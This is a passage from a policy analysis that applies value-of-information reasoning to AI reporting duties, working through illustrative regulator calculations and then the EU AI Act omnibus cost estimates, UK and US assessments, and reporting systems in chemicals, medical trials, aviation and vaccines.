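Health and social researchers routinely scale up in this way. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* compares programmes for young offenders by running 10,000 simulations of their costs and effects. Course House did best on average, but another programme did better in some simulations. Knowing in advance which would be better was worth €46,000 per adolescent. For all 3,820 eligible adolescents, this perfect information would be worth about €176 million.

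Multiplying is right only if each authority has its own decision to make and would otherwise make it without the information. If the provider responds to one country's recall by fixing the system everywhere, the other four countries gain from the recall but not from their own copies of the report.

The authorities also need to use the same measure of value. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* examines two departments of one organisation that are equally averse to risk but face different decisions. For some levels of risk aversion, one department's information ranked higher when measured by the gain in expected utility, while the other's ranked higher when measured by the most each department should pay for it. Under the paper's assumptions, this maximum payment, known as Howard's price, was the same whether a department or headquarters calculated it. National authorities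 that want to add up their figures should therefore state them in euros.

Wider sharing also has risks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on the government institutes that test AI models, warns that if companies think their information will be shared too widely, they may hold back what they aren't legally obliged to give. Making disclosure mandatory reduces that problem but not the risk of a leak.

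### When the duty changes what firms do

A firm that knows it will have to report its accidents may try harder to avoid them. The formulas leave out this benefit because it arises even if nobody reads the reports, as long as the firm expects that somebody might. If extra testing lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to 4%, the expected loss without any action by the regulator falls from €10 million to €8 million. With the reports, it falls further, to €4.64 million.

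The whole duty is then worth €5.36 million, minus the cost of testing. That is less than the sum of the two effects measured separately (€2 million and €4.45 million), because when there are fewer defects, reporting uncovers fewer of them. An assessor should calculate the total with and without the duty and take the difference, rather than add the two effects.

Firms can also respond by looking less closely. A provider that doesn't investigate a strange output may never learn that it has something to report. If the duty discouraged investigation enough to cut detection from 60% to 40%, the reports would be worth €2.65 million. If firms also fixed fewer faults on their own initiative, the duty could do net harm. Penalties for late reporting would discourage investigation, while lenient treatment for honest reporting would encourage it, so the value of a duty depends partly on how the authority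 treats the firms that comply.

### When the probabilities are in dispute

The chance of a defect drives the whole calculation, and for AI it is often the figure that people disagree about most. Changing only that figure in the example gives these results:

| Chance of a defect | Best choice without reports | Value of perfect information | Value of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Leave alone | €0.9 million | €0 |
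| 1% | Leave alone | €1.8 million | €0.09 million |
| 2% | Leave alone | €3.6 million | €1.18 million |
| 5% | Leave alone | €9 million | €4.45 million |
| 10% | Either | €18 million | €9.9 million |
| 20% | Order the fix | €16 million | €0.8 million |
| 30% | Order the fix | €14 million | €0 |

The reports are worth most when the regulator has no clear reason to prefer either choice, and nothing when it is confident enough to disregard them. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible and someone who thinks it is obvious can therefore agree that the reports are useless. Two officials who put the chance of a defect at 1% and 2% will disagree about whether the duty covers its filing cost. An assessor can at least calculate the chance at which the duty breaks even, which here is just under 1.5%.

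Good's proof doesn't cover people who reason with a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%, instead of a single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that his result fails to generalise under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with imprecise probabilities. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern find situations in which someone who uses a set of probabilities does better to ignore even relevant information, partly because new evidence can widen the range instead of narrowing it. Officials can largely avoid this gap in the theory by calculating the value at several points in the range, as the table does.

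### When the possible loss is enormous

In the example, reports become more valuable as the possible harm grows, but only up to a point, after which they become worthless. If the harm were €2 billion instead of €200 million, the regulator would expect to lose €100 million by doing nothing and would order the €20 million fix at once. It would do so even without an alarm, because a 2.2% chance of losing €2 billion is still an expected loss greater than the cost of the fix. The reports would therefore not affect its decision. Where a cheap precaution exists against a catastrophe, the authority should take it without waiting for reports.

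Reports matter more when the precaution is very expensive, but their value then depends on tiny probabilities. Suppose a disaster would cost €1 trillion and the only way to prevent it costs €10 billion. With the same error rates, the reports are worth about €2.5 billion if the chance of disaster is 1 in 200, about €95 million if it is 1 in 1,000, and nothing if it is 1 in 2,000. An assessor should report such a figure separately when there are no past disasters from which to estimate the probability, because the figure would dwarf every ordinary cost and benefit.

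### When firms choose what to report

The calculation so far allows for errors in the reports but not for providers' incentives. Providers decide which tests to run and how to describe the results, and they would usually prefer to avoid a recall. If they kept quiet about half of the defects they now report, detection would fall from 60% to 30% and the reports would be worth €1.75 million.

A firm can also remove a report's value without hiding anything. Suppose the chance of a defect is 20%, high enough that the regulator would normally order the fix, and firms design the safety tests. They choose tests that pass every sound system but also 44% of defective ones. The regulator knows this, but after a pass the chance of a defect is still just under the 10% needed to make the fix worthwhile, so it leaves the systems alone.

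The providers' expected spending on fixes falls from €20 million to about €2.2 million, while the regulator's expected loss falls only from €20 million to €19.84 million. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*. The reports change the regulator's decision in 89% of cases, so the duty would look like a success in a survey of how often officials acted on reports, even though nearly all of the benefit goes to the firms.

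This matters most for evaluation reports under laws such as California's SB 53, which let developers decide most of what the reports contain. An authority that can choose the tests, or send its own testers, gets more value from a report of the same length.

### When information does harm

Good's result holds for someone who can ignore the information and will draw the right conclusions from it. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who doubts they will revise their beliefs correctly can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant evidence. Public authorities have reason for such doubt, because an official who wrongly dismisses an alarm may face an inquiry, and the authority may therefore act on every alarm. With false alarms at 50%, that policy would cost €10.1 million in fixes and €4 million in missed defects. The total expected loss of €14.1 million is €4.1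 million more than with no reports at all.

Other people's reactions can also reduce the value of information. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that competitors may change their behaviour when someone gathers information, so the decision-maker cannot treat the situation as fixed. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* finds that acquiring information publicly can make its value negative.

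AI developers are competitors of this kind. *Racing to the precipice* models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each can go faster by skimping on safety, and finds that the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. If an evaluation report reveals how capable a new AI model is, a rival could cut its own testing short, although a rival that learned it was well ahead might feel able to slow down.

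In the example, this effect would have to be large to outweigh the benefit. If publishing the reports led developers to take more risks and raised the chance of a defect from 5% to 8%, the expected loss would be €8.28 million, still below the €10 million without reports. If the chance rose to 10%, the expected loss would be €10.1 million, slightly above it.

Confidential reporting avoids much of this danger. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends sending information about emerging high-impact capabilities to government AI safety institutes and protecting it in proportion to the risk, partly because disclosure could intensify competition between developers. But other developers don't benefit from reports they can't see. Incident reports and capability evaluations may therefore need different rules, since rivals learn much less about who is ahead from a description of a fault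 and its remedy than from a capability evaluation.

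## How AI reporting duties have been costed in the EU, UK and US

Official estimates for AI reporting duties mostly cover hours, wages and numbers of firms, and include few of the inputs needed to calculate the value of information. The EU, UK and US have described the benefits of information in words rather than numbers, if at all, and some of their cost sums don't add up.

### The first EU estimate

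When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it relied on a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies. The researchers took an average AI system costing about €170,000 and used the Standard Cost Model to price each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Documentation and record-keeping came to €4,390 and information for users to €3,627. Together these come to about €8,000, or 200 hours of work at the €40 hourly rate the Commission used for a similar calculation in 2025. The requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness brought the total to a little over €29,000.

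The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the digital omnibus proposals, repeats the main figures from 2021. Most careful firms would do some of the compliance work anyway, and for companies that follow standard business procedures, the Commission had put the maximum cost at around €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and put the maximum cost for all providers together at €100 million to €500 million a year, with around €100 million more for verification.

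The difference between €29,000 and €10,000 caused a public argument. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, used the supporting study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers replied that their full figure applied only to high-risk systems at firms that did none of the required work already. Both sides used the same hours and wages, but they disagreed about how many systems the Act would cover and how much of that work firms would do anyway.

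The Commission described the benefits in words. It expected fewer deaths and injuries from AI in products, less unintended discrimination, and more trust in AI, which would encourage people to use it. In a recital to the proposal, it said the EU database was meant to help the Commission and national authorities with their work and to make high-risk systems more visible to the public. It put no value in euros on the database or on incident reports.

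The 2021 assessment also left out a duty that later became controversial. The original proposal classed every system in a listed area, such as hiring, as high-risk. During the negotiations, legislators let providers exempt systems they judge to pose no significant risk, but still required them to register those systems. Nobody estimated what this registration would cost or achieve before the requirement became law.

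### What the Commission counted in 2025

In its 2025 staff document, the Commission claimed that its changes to the AI Act would save between €297 million and €433 million a year. It calculated five savings:

| Proposed change | Claimed yearly saving | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requiring companies to ensure AI literacy among staff | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
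| Delay the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready | €68–204 million | Compliance would cost 34% more without standards |
| Move some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office | €3.7 million | Governments need 62 fewer staff |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms save €2,000 each |
| End the registration of exempted systems | €148,500 | 1,485 firms save €100 each |

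The literacy duty, which made companies ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, accounts for more than half of the total even at the top of the range. The Commission surveyed companies that had promised under the AI Pact to apply parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. About 36% of those who answered the question put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year. The Commission reduced this to an average of €1,000 because large companies were overrepresented and many firms train their staff anyway. Both are good reasons for a lower figure, but the Commission did not show how it calculated €1,000.

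Training staff is also mostly a substantive compliance cost, but the Commission listed the saving as administrative, which lets it count towards the EU's reduction target.

The 34% comes from the same survey. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, about 13% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and about 27% expected a rise of 20 to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission did not show how it averaged these answers, but the result is 34% if the top group is counted as 80%, the other two groups as the middle of their bands, and everyone who gave no figure as zero. Leaving out those who gave no figure would produce about 57%.

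The percentages fit a group of 15 or 30 companies. If the group was that size, the saving of up to €204 million a year is based on guesses by 9 or 18 of them. The Commission also listed this saving as recurring, although the extra cost would disappear once the standards were ready, and the proposal allowed the delay to last until August 2028 at the latest.

The Commission miscalculated how many small mid-caps, which are firms just above the size limit for small and medium-sized companies, develop high-risk AI systems. It started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that 10% of the developers have high-risk systems. These figures give about 520 firms, but the Commission's result was 1,250. It probably left out the 41%, since the other figures alone give 1,267. With 520 firms, the estimated saving would be about €1 million instead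 of €2.5 million.

That mistake overstates the saving, but counting missing answers as zero understates another, so the errors don't all favour deregulation. The Commission still published these savings to the nearest €100,000 or finer, whereas an official who had to defend a benefit estimate of this quality would probably leave it out.

### How a register entry came to cost €100

The Commission priced registration with the Standard Cost Model. It had to estimate the number of firms first:

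- The EU has about 1.65 million enterprises with at least ten employees, and 13.5% of them use AI. That gives 222,750.
- A third of those also develop AI, which leaves 74,250.
- High-risk applications make up 10% of AI applications, and the Commission used this as a proxy for the share of firms affected. That leaves 7,425.
- At most 20% of these could claim the exemption, which leaves 1,485.

It then assumed that registration takes no more than 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100 per firm. That time covers reading the requirements, registering the company once and entering each system's details, most of which the provider already has. For 1,485 firms, the total is €148,500 a year, between 0.03% and 0.05% of the savings claimed for the AI Act changes.

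The Commission called the 222,750 companies an upper limit, but the figure excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which include many AI start-ups. It also excludes providers outside the EU, who have to register if they sell there. The time estimate is per company, although a company with several exempted systems has to enter each of them. The €148,500 saving, however, may be too high. It is supposed to recur every year, but a provider registers itself only once and a system only when it first goes on sale, so the saving would stay that large only if an equal number of new firms arrived each year.

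Even if there were three times as many firms and each spent three times as long, the duty would cost about €1.3 million a year, still less than half a percent of the claimed savings.

The Commission's reason for ending the duty is more open to question than its arithmetic. It called the burden "not justified because these AI systems do not pose significant risk", but that judgment about risk is made by the provider. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications might decide that it does only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The company's register entry is worth very little if that is right. But if the software in fact ranks the applicants, the company has wrongly skipped the Act's rules on testing and human oversight, and the entry gives a regulator or a customer a chance to notice.

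The value of the duty therefore depends on how many providers misclassify their systems and how many of those errors somebody would catch through the register. The Commission estimated neither number. It effectively assumed that every provider classifies its systems correctly, in which case the 2.5 hours spent on registration would be wasted.

In the staff document's section on whether the changes would preserve the Act's objectives, the Commission wrote that its amendments would not affect safety, because the same systems and requirements would remain covered. It discussed fundamental rights only in relation to the delay to the high-risk rules. It did not consider what authorities, customers or the public would lose if exempted systems left the register.

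Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request. This duty would have been a reasonable substitute for registration if authorities had another way to learn which systems to ask about.

### The objections and the final law

Two EU bodies replied to the proposal in January 2026. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) they supported less paperwork in general but asked legislators to keep this duty. They argued that several groups would use the entries:

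- **The public** could see why a provider thinks its system poses no significant risk.
- **Deployers**, the organisations that use AI systems, could check a product before choosing it and manage its risks afterwards.
- **Authorities** would learn of a system before it reached the market, and could then request the provider's documents and take enforcement action if necessary.

The two bodies also expected the duty to influence providers that regulators never contact. Without it, they wrote, a provider would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They cited research by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that found differing interpretations of the rules and a risk of incorrect assessments. They weighed these concerns against the savings estimated by the Commission, which they called negligible.

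The opinion does not quantify the benefits either. But the claimed saving is only €148,500, so a list of plausible uses may be enough to show that the Commission's analysis was incomplete. The opinion is weaker as evidence that the register would work, because no authority had used the register for this purpose and nobody could say how often an entry leads to an inspection. A provider who deliberately hides a high-risk system may not register it at all, in which case the register would mainly catch honest mistakes and careless claims.

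Some respondents to the Commission's call for evidence complained about the burden of registering exempted systems. The attention that a public entry draws to a company is a stronger argument against registration than the €100. Journalists may ask why hiring software is exempt, and customers may be put off by seeing a product in a database of high-risk systems. The Standard Cost Model omits any resulting loss, which could easily exceed €100 per firm. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that publishing an assessment could harm a provider's reputation, but considered this proportionate to the systems' possible risks. Some of what providers would regard as the cost of the duty is therefore the pressure that makes them classify carefully, though for a provider with a harmless product that pressure is simply a loss.

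The final law follows the two bodies on the main point. In its recitals, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Without the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries, the entry still has seven of its nine items:

- the provider's name and contact details
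- the details of anyone who files on the provider's behalf
- the details of the provider's authorised representative, if it has one
- the system's trade name and any reference that identifies it
- its intended purpose
- the legal condition under which the provider claims the exemption
- its status, such as on the market or withdrawn.

A regulator with enough staff loses little, since it can find the system in the database and request the full assessment. Journalists and customers lose more because they have no right to request it.

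Providers save very little from the deletions. Even if the two items had taken up half of the 2.5 hours, the change would save all firms combined about €74,000 a year. The summary might have taken less time than this assumes, since the provider has to write the full assessment anyway.

Legislators also softened the change to the AI literacy duty. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level, so some of the €222.75 million should remain a cost. The largest and smallest savings in the Commission's table both came from proposals that the Parliament and the Council did not accept as written.

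### Whether the cost figure mattered

The €148,500 is too small to explain why the Commission wanted to end the duty. The EU's reduction target requires cuts of €37.5 billion a year, about 250,000 times as much. Registration was not a leading complaint in the consultations either. In the Commission's survey of small and medium-sized firms, 30% named uncertainty about the law's scope as a difficulty, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and only 8% named bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures.

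The Commission grouped the change with others meant to keep burdens proportionate to their aims. It may have thought it odd to put systems that aren't high-risk into a database for high-risk systems. It was also under political pressure to find simplifications, and this one needed only a few deletions. The staff document doesn't show which reason mattered most.

The duty was vulnerable because the Commission entered no benefit for it, so any saving above zero was enough to recommend abolition. The published cost figure was tiny, so this case doesn't support the simplest complaint about impact assessments, that a large cost figure outweighs a benefit nobody measured. An estimate of how many exemptions are mistaken might have changed the recommendation, but better figures for hours and wages would not.

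The episode also shows that a low cost estimate can help those defending a duty. Because the Commission had put the saving in euros, the EDPB and EDPS could point out how little firms would gain. That would have been harder if the Commission had written only that the change would "reduce burdens".

### A single portal for cybersecurity incidents

In the same staff document, the Commission also assessed its proposal for a single online portal for reporting cyberattacks, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At present, a company that suffers a cyberattack may have to notify several authorities under different EU laws. Under the proposal, it would report once, and the portal would send the information to every authority entitled to it. The authorities would receive the same information as before.

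Like automatic form-filling, the portal would save time without removing anything a regulator uses. It would cover the main cybersecurity law (NIS2), the data protection law (GDPR), and laws on finance, critical infrastructure, electricity, aviation and digital identity. The Commission did not include the AI Act, so a provider whose AI system failed because of a cyberattack could still have to file a separate AI incident report. The Commission estimates that connecting one more law to the portal costs about €500,000.

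The Commission assumed that reporting an incident takes 12 hours of staff time at €36.50 an hour, and rounded the result to €440. The 12 hours include deciding whether the incident is reportable, collecting the data and submitting the reports. The Commission assumed that the portal would halve this cost, because one study found that 82% of surveyed organisations had to notify more than one authority. That is probably optimistic, because sending one form instead of two does not halve the time needed to find out what happened.

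On the other hand, the €440 figure may be too low. Small and medium-sized firms told the Commission that a report costs between €500 and €35,000 once they include related expenses. At a meeting in October 2025, companies named several types of expense but could not quantify them. An assessor would face the same difficulty with AI incident reports, although companies have years of experience with cyberattacks and almost none with reportable AI incidents.

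The number of reports is far more uncertain than their price. The Commission published two calculations with different assumptions:

| | Reports at the 2024 level | Every incident reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 1,340 | 188,800 |
| Cost without the portal | €589,600 | €83.1 million |
| Cost with the portal | €294,800 | €41.5 million |
| Claimed saving | €294,800 | €41.5 million |

The larger saving is about 140 times the smaller one. The Commission got 188,800 incidents by multiplying 160,000 organisations by 1.18 incidents a year, a rate from a survey described in a press release by Cloudflare, which sells cybersecurity services. Some of those incidents were probably too minor for the law to require a report, so the difference between 1,340 and 188,800 includes reports that firms weren't required to make as well as those they failed to make.

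The claimed saving of €41.5 million is the difference in cost between full reporting through the portal and full reporting without it, which has never happened. If the portal led firms to report everything, their total spending would rise from about €590,000 a year to €41.5 million, roughly 70 times as much. The extra spending could be worthwhile, but only if the extra reports are useful to somebody.

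At the 2024 level of reporting, the portal would save businesses €294,800, but ENISA would need €6 million to build it and €560,000 a year for eight staff to run it, at the Commission's rate of €70,000 each. The Commission reached a more favourable result by adding what member states would save by not building 27 national portals, though it did not show that they would otherwise build them. It also left out savings on cross-border reports of personal data breaches, which could be substantial. Businesses that answered an earlier consultation liked both national portals and an EU one, rating them 4.78 and 4.62 out of 6.

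Here the Commission did describe what the information is for. It wrote that firms report too few incidents, partly because the rules are complex. It argued that more reports would give authorities a "fuller and more accurate picture" and let them draw better lessons, which would make critical services more resilient. It also recognised that filling in several forms takes incident response teams away from dealing with the attack.

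The Commission did not put a value in euros on any of this, but its officials did argue in the cybersecurity chapter that reports have value, which supported their proposal. They left that argument out of the AI chapter, where it would have counted against ending registration. The omission may not have been deliberate, since different teams may have written the two chapters. Requiring every chapter to answer the same questions about information would have exposed the difference.

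The portal is not yet law. It is part of the omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which has moved more slowly than the one on AI. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed a negotiating position. The position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, expects negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission to follow. The same package would change the rules on personal data and AI training. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects those changes to cause debate, so they may be harder to negotiate than incident reporting.

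### The UK's 2023 assessment

The UK government assessed whole systems of AI regulation instead of individual duties. In its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology compared three options with doing nothing. Under Option 1, existing regulators would apply principles to AI without any new law. Under Option 2, which the department preferred, regulators would have a legal duty to take the principles into account, with support from a central government team. Under Option 3, a new AI regulator would enforce requirements similar to those in the EU's AI Act.

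| | Option 1: principles only | Option 2: duty on regulators | Option 3: new regulator and requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs over ten years | £203.4 million | £387.0 million | £7,566.7 million |
| Benefits with a money value | £35.9 million | £35.9 million | £56.7 million |
| Net result | −£167.6 million | −£351.1 million | −£7,510.1 million |
| Net direct cost to business per year | £18.4 million | £29.7 million | £834.3 million |

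On these figures, all three options are worse than doing nothing. The department put a money value on only one benefit, the extra demand for AI products if regulation makes people trust them more. It described the reduction in harm, which is the main purpose of regulating AI, in words but left it out of the totals.

The department recommended Option 2, although it costs £184 million more than Option 1 over ten years and has the same monetised benefit. It expected Option 2 to reduce harm more because regulators would be better able to apply the principles, but it did not put a monetary value on that extra reduction.

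The department judged that Option 3 "provides the greatest benefits to consumers", including a large reduction in harm, but rejected it because of the much higher burden on business. To match Option 2, Option 3 would have needed about £7.2 billion more in unpriced benefits over ten years. The department may well have been right that Option 3 would fall short, but readers can't check because it did not say how much harm it expected either option to prevent.

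The cost estimates are also less reliable than they look. The department assumed that 3,269 AI businesses, and 40% of nearly 432,000 businesses that use AI, would act to comply under Option 3. For Option 2 it assumed 80% of the AI businesses and 10% of the users would do so, with each AI business paying 10% of its Option 3 cost. The ratio between the two options' costs therefore partly reflects these assumptions. The department tested different values for the main inputs and said it was seeking better evidence through the consultation.

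Option 2 imposed no new mandatory obligations on businesses. But the central team would have had to monitor how well the system worked, assess risks across the economy and look out for new ones, according to the government's accompanying policy paper. The department counted the team's cost to government and described the benefit to business as greater clarity and certainty about the rules.

This arrangement appeals to a government that wants to limit burdens, because monitoring appears as public spending and firms have no forms to fill in. But the team would have had to rely on public sources, other regulators and whatever companies chose to tell it. An incident-reporting duty might have made the team more useful at a modest cost, but the department did not include that option. It compared a package with no new duties for firms to one that cost nearly 20 times as much. A policy with only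 a few targeted reporting duties would have fallen between the two.

### The US reporting proposal and California's law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has produced the closest thing to a US federal cost estimate for frontier AI reporting. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or that had a very large computing cluster. These companies would also have had to answer questions about how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found.

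The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would qualify and that the paperwork would take them about 5,000 hours in total, or around 330 hours each. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the total would be $500,000, a trivial amount for firms that spend billions on computing. The bureau's figure covers only time, so it leaves out the cost of a leak.

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires US agencies to publish estimates of the burden of reporting duties and to explain why they need the information. An agency must certify that a collection has "practical utility", which the Act defines as the agency's ability to use the information, particularly to process it in a timely and useful way. This requirement addresses the value of the information more directly than anything in the Standard Cost Model, and it applies even to small duties that need no full cost-benefit analysis. It is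 limited because the agency certifies its own proposal and doesn't have to say how much the information will improve its decisions.

The bureau explained that the government wanted to use the reports to find out how many companies could build the most capable models, so that it could judge whether the defence industry had access to the AI it needed and whether to encourage more development. The government also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for defence use and secure against cyberattacks. The bureau's estimate comes closer than the other official estimates described here to naming the decisions that a report would inform, but the bureau did not estimate how likely the reports were to change those decisions.

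The proposal rested on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalised the rule. His administration objected to the whole order as a barrier to American AI development, so neither the 5,000 hours of paperwork nor the stated uses decided the outcome.

California's legislature does not write impact assessments for its bills. Its appropriations committees examine what a bill would cost the state. For SB 53, this includes the cost to the emergency services office of receiving incident reports and to the attorney general of enforcing the law. The committees' review does not cover what developers spend on writing reports or any accidents that the reports prevent.

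This is almost the reverse of the Standard Cost Model, which counts the firm's time but not the regulator's. A fiscal analysis at least requires someone to ask whether the office can handle the reports. It can also discourage the legislature from paying for enough staff, because each official hired to read incident reports appears only as a cost to the state.

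## What reporting duties achieved in other fields

No government has put a value on AI reports, but regulators of chemicals, medicines and aircraft have collected reports for decades, and researchers have measured what some of those reports achieved. The evidence is strongest for reports that go to an authority that can act on them, and weakest for disclosures that rely on consumers to act on the information themselves.

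### A faster test for toxic chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made one of the most complete calculations of what information is worth to a regulator. It compared two ways of finding a safe daily dose of an untested chemical. Traditionally, a laboratory doses rodents for two years and officials then write a full assessment. Under the new method, the laboratory doses rats for five days and measures changes in gene activity. Harrill (2024), in *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)*, puts the traditional process at about $4 million and eight years, and the new one at about $200,000 and less than a year. The new method's result is somewhat less certain.

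The agency ran 360 scenarios. In half of them the regulator weighs the health gains from restricting a chemical against the cost of controls, and in the other half it acts whenever the risk passes a fixed limit. The scenarios also varied how many people were exposed, how much each illness cost and how expensive the controls were. These are the results for a regulator that weighs costs, with medium exposure and benefits counted over 20 years:

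| | Five-day test | Two-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the result arrived at once | $112.1 billion | $142.7 billion |
| Loss from delay | $11.3 billion | $168.6 billion |
| Net value after the cost of testing | $100.9 billion | −$25.9 billion |

Harrill gives the last two rows, and the first follows from them. The two-year test provides better information, which would be worth about $30 billion more if it were available without a wait. But people remain exposed while the regulator waits, and in this scenario eight years of exposure costs more than the information is worth. The regulator would do better to act immediately on what it already knows.

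For the regulator that weighs costs, the five-day test was the better choice in 82% of scenarios, and neither test was worth doing in the other 18%. For the regulator with a fixed limit, the five-day test had the higher net benefit in 89% of scenarios. *Value of Information Case Study* (Paoli, 2023) reported results from an earlier version with fewer scenarios. In that version, for the regulator that weighs costs, the two-year test had a negative net value in 48% of scenarios, compared with 19% for the five-day test.

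These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The agency asked outside scientists to review the study, and their *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (2024) found the general approach sound. But the panel warned that the results assume nothing is already known about the chemical, and that they don't justify dropping the traditional assessment in other contexts. It also asked for better support for the assumption that a regulator with a fixed limit would cut exposure by 90% once it acted, since the reductions from real decisions have varied very widely.

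A calculation that assigns a high cost to delay also tends to favour the fastest option. *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold* (Simon, Ryman and Becker) applied the EPA's framework to a default safety limit that requires no new animal test. The default had lower delay costs and a higher return than either test in all nine exposure scenarios. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, collaborated on the paper. The result may be right, but it depends on a good estimate of the accuracy lost by not testing.

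According to a 2023 draft of EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs*, the framework gives no value to one benefit of testing, greater confidence that a chemical is safe, largely because experts don't agree on how to price it.

### Choosing which medical trials to fund

Health agencies face a similar problem when they decide whether to pay for another trial. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, reanalysed six appraisals for NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to fund. For each, they calculated the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any trial could be worth.

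The ceilings ranged from £2.8 million to £865 million. The lowest was for a newer way of preparing cervical screening samples, so a £3 million study of that method could not have paid for itself. The highest was for using clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in stroke patients. An actual clopidogrel trial would have been worth less, partly because some doctors would have ignored the result. The core analysis took about four weeks, using existing economic models.

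*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a later American experiment that tested whether such figures change decisions. The researchers valued nine proposed cancer trials for the committee that decides which to send to the National Cancer Institute for funding. The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. Some were negative partly because a successful trial could lead doctors to prescribe very expensive drugs.

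Committee members scored each of the nine proposals before and after seeing its estimate. Eight scores changed, but no recommendation switched between approval and rejection. The score that stayed the same belonged to the proposal with the highest estimated value, which had started with the worst score. By the method's own standard, the estimates had no value for those nine decisions. They might have mattered under a fixed budget, because the ranking of the proposals did change.

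Few health researchers use value of information analysis. Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne (2015), in *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments*, found it in 25 of 203 British assessments that combined a review of the evidence with an economic model. Espinoza and Gauthier (2022), in *Use of Value of Information in the Context of the Cancer Drug*, found it still "scarcely employed" in later assessments. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of how those networks set their priorities, found six studies (8%) that used quantitative approaches. Health agencies have trained economists and decades of trial data, yet most drug appraisals don't include such an analysis. An official who has neither resource can fairly ask why a small reporting duty should get one.

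### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national reporting programme. In 1976 it handed the programme to NASA, because crews were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and others now send NASA about 100,000 reports a year. Analysts with flying or air traffic experience read the reports, remove the names, and alert the FAA or others who can fix urgent hazards. The FAA does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection excludes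 accidents and crimes.

The programme is voluntary, so it can't show what a legal duty would add. NASA also warns against using the reports to measure how common a hazard is, since nobody knows what share of events people report. The programme's effect on accidents is also hard to isolate. American airlines became much safer over the following decades, but after the same crash the FAA also required them to fit equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground.

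A collision in January 2025 showed that collecting safety data achieves little when nobody acts on it. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near that airport when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The board's chair said that the Federal Aviation Administration could have used this information at any time to identify the danger.

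### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators need reports from patients and doctors because trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. American manufacturers must report the suspected side effects they learn of, while doctors mostly do so voluntarily.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the US in 1998. By July 1999, the national system for reporting health problems after vaccination had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. That month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Follow-up studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, vaccinating all of the roughly four million children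 born in the US each year would have caused about 400 extra cases annually.

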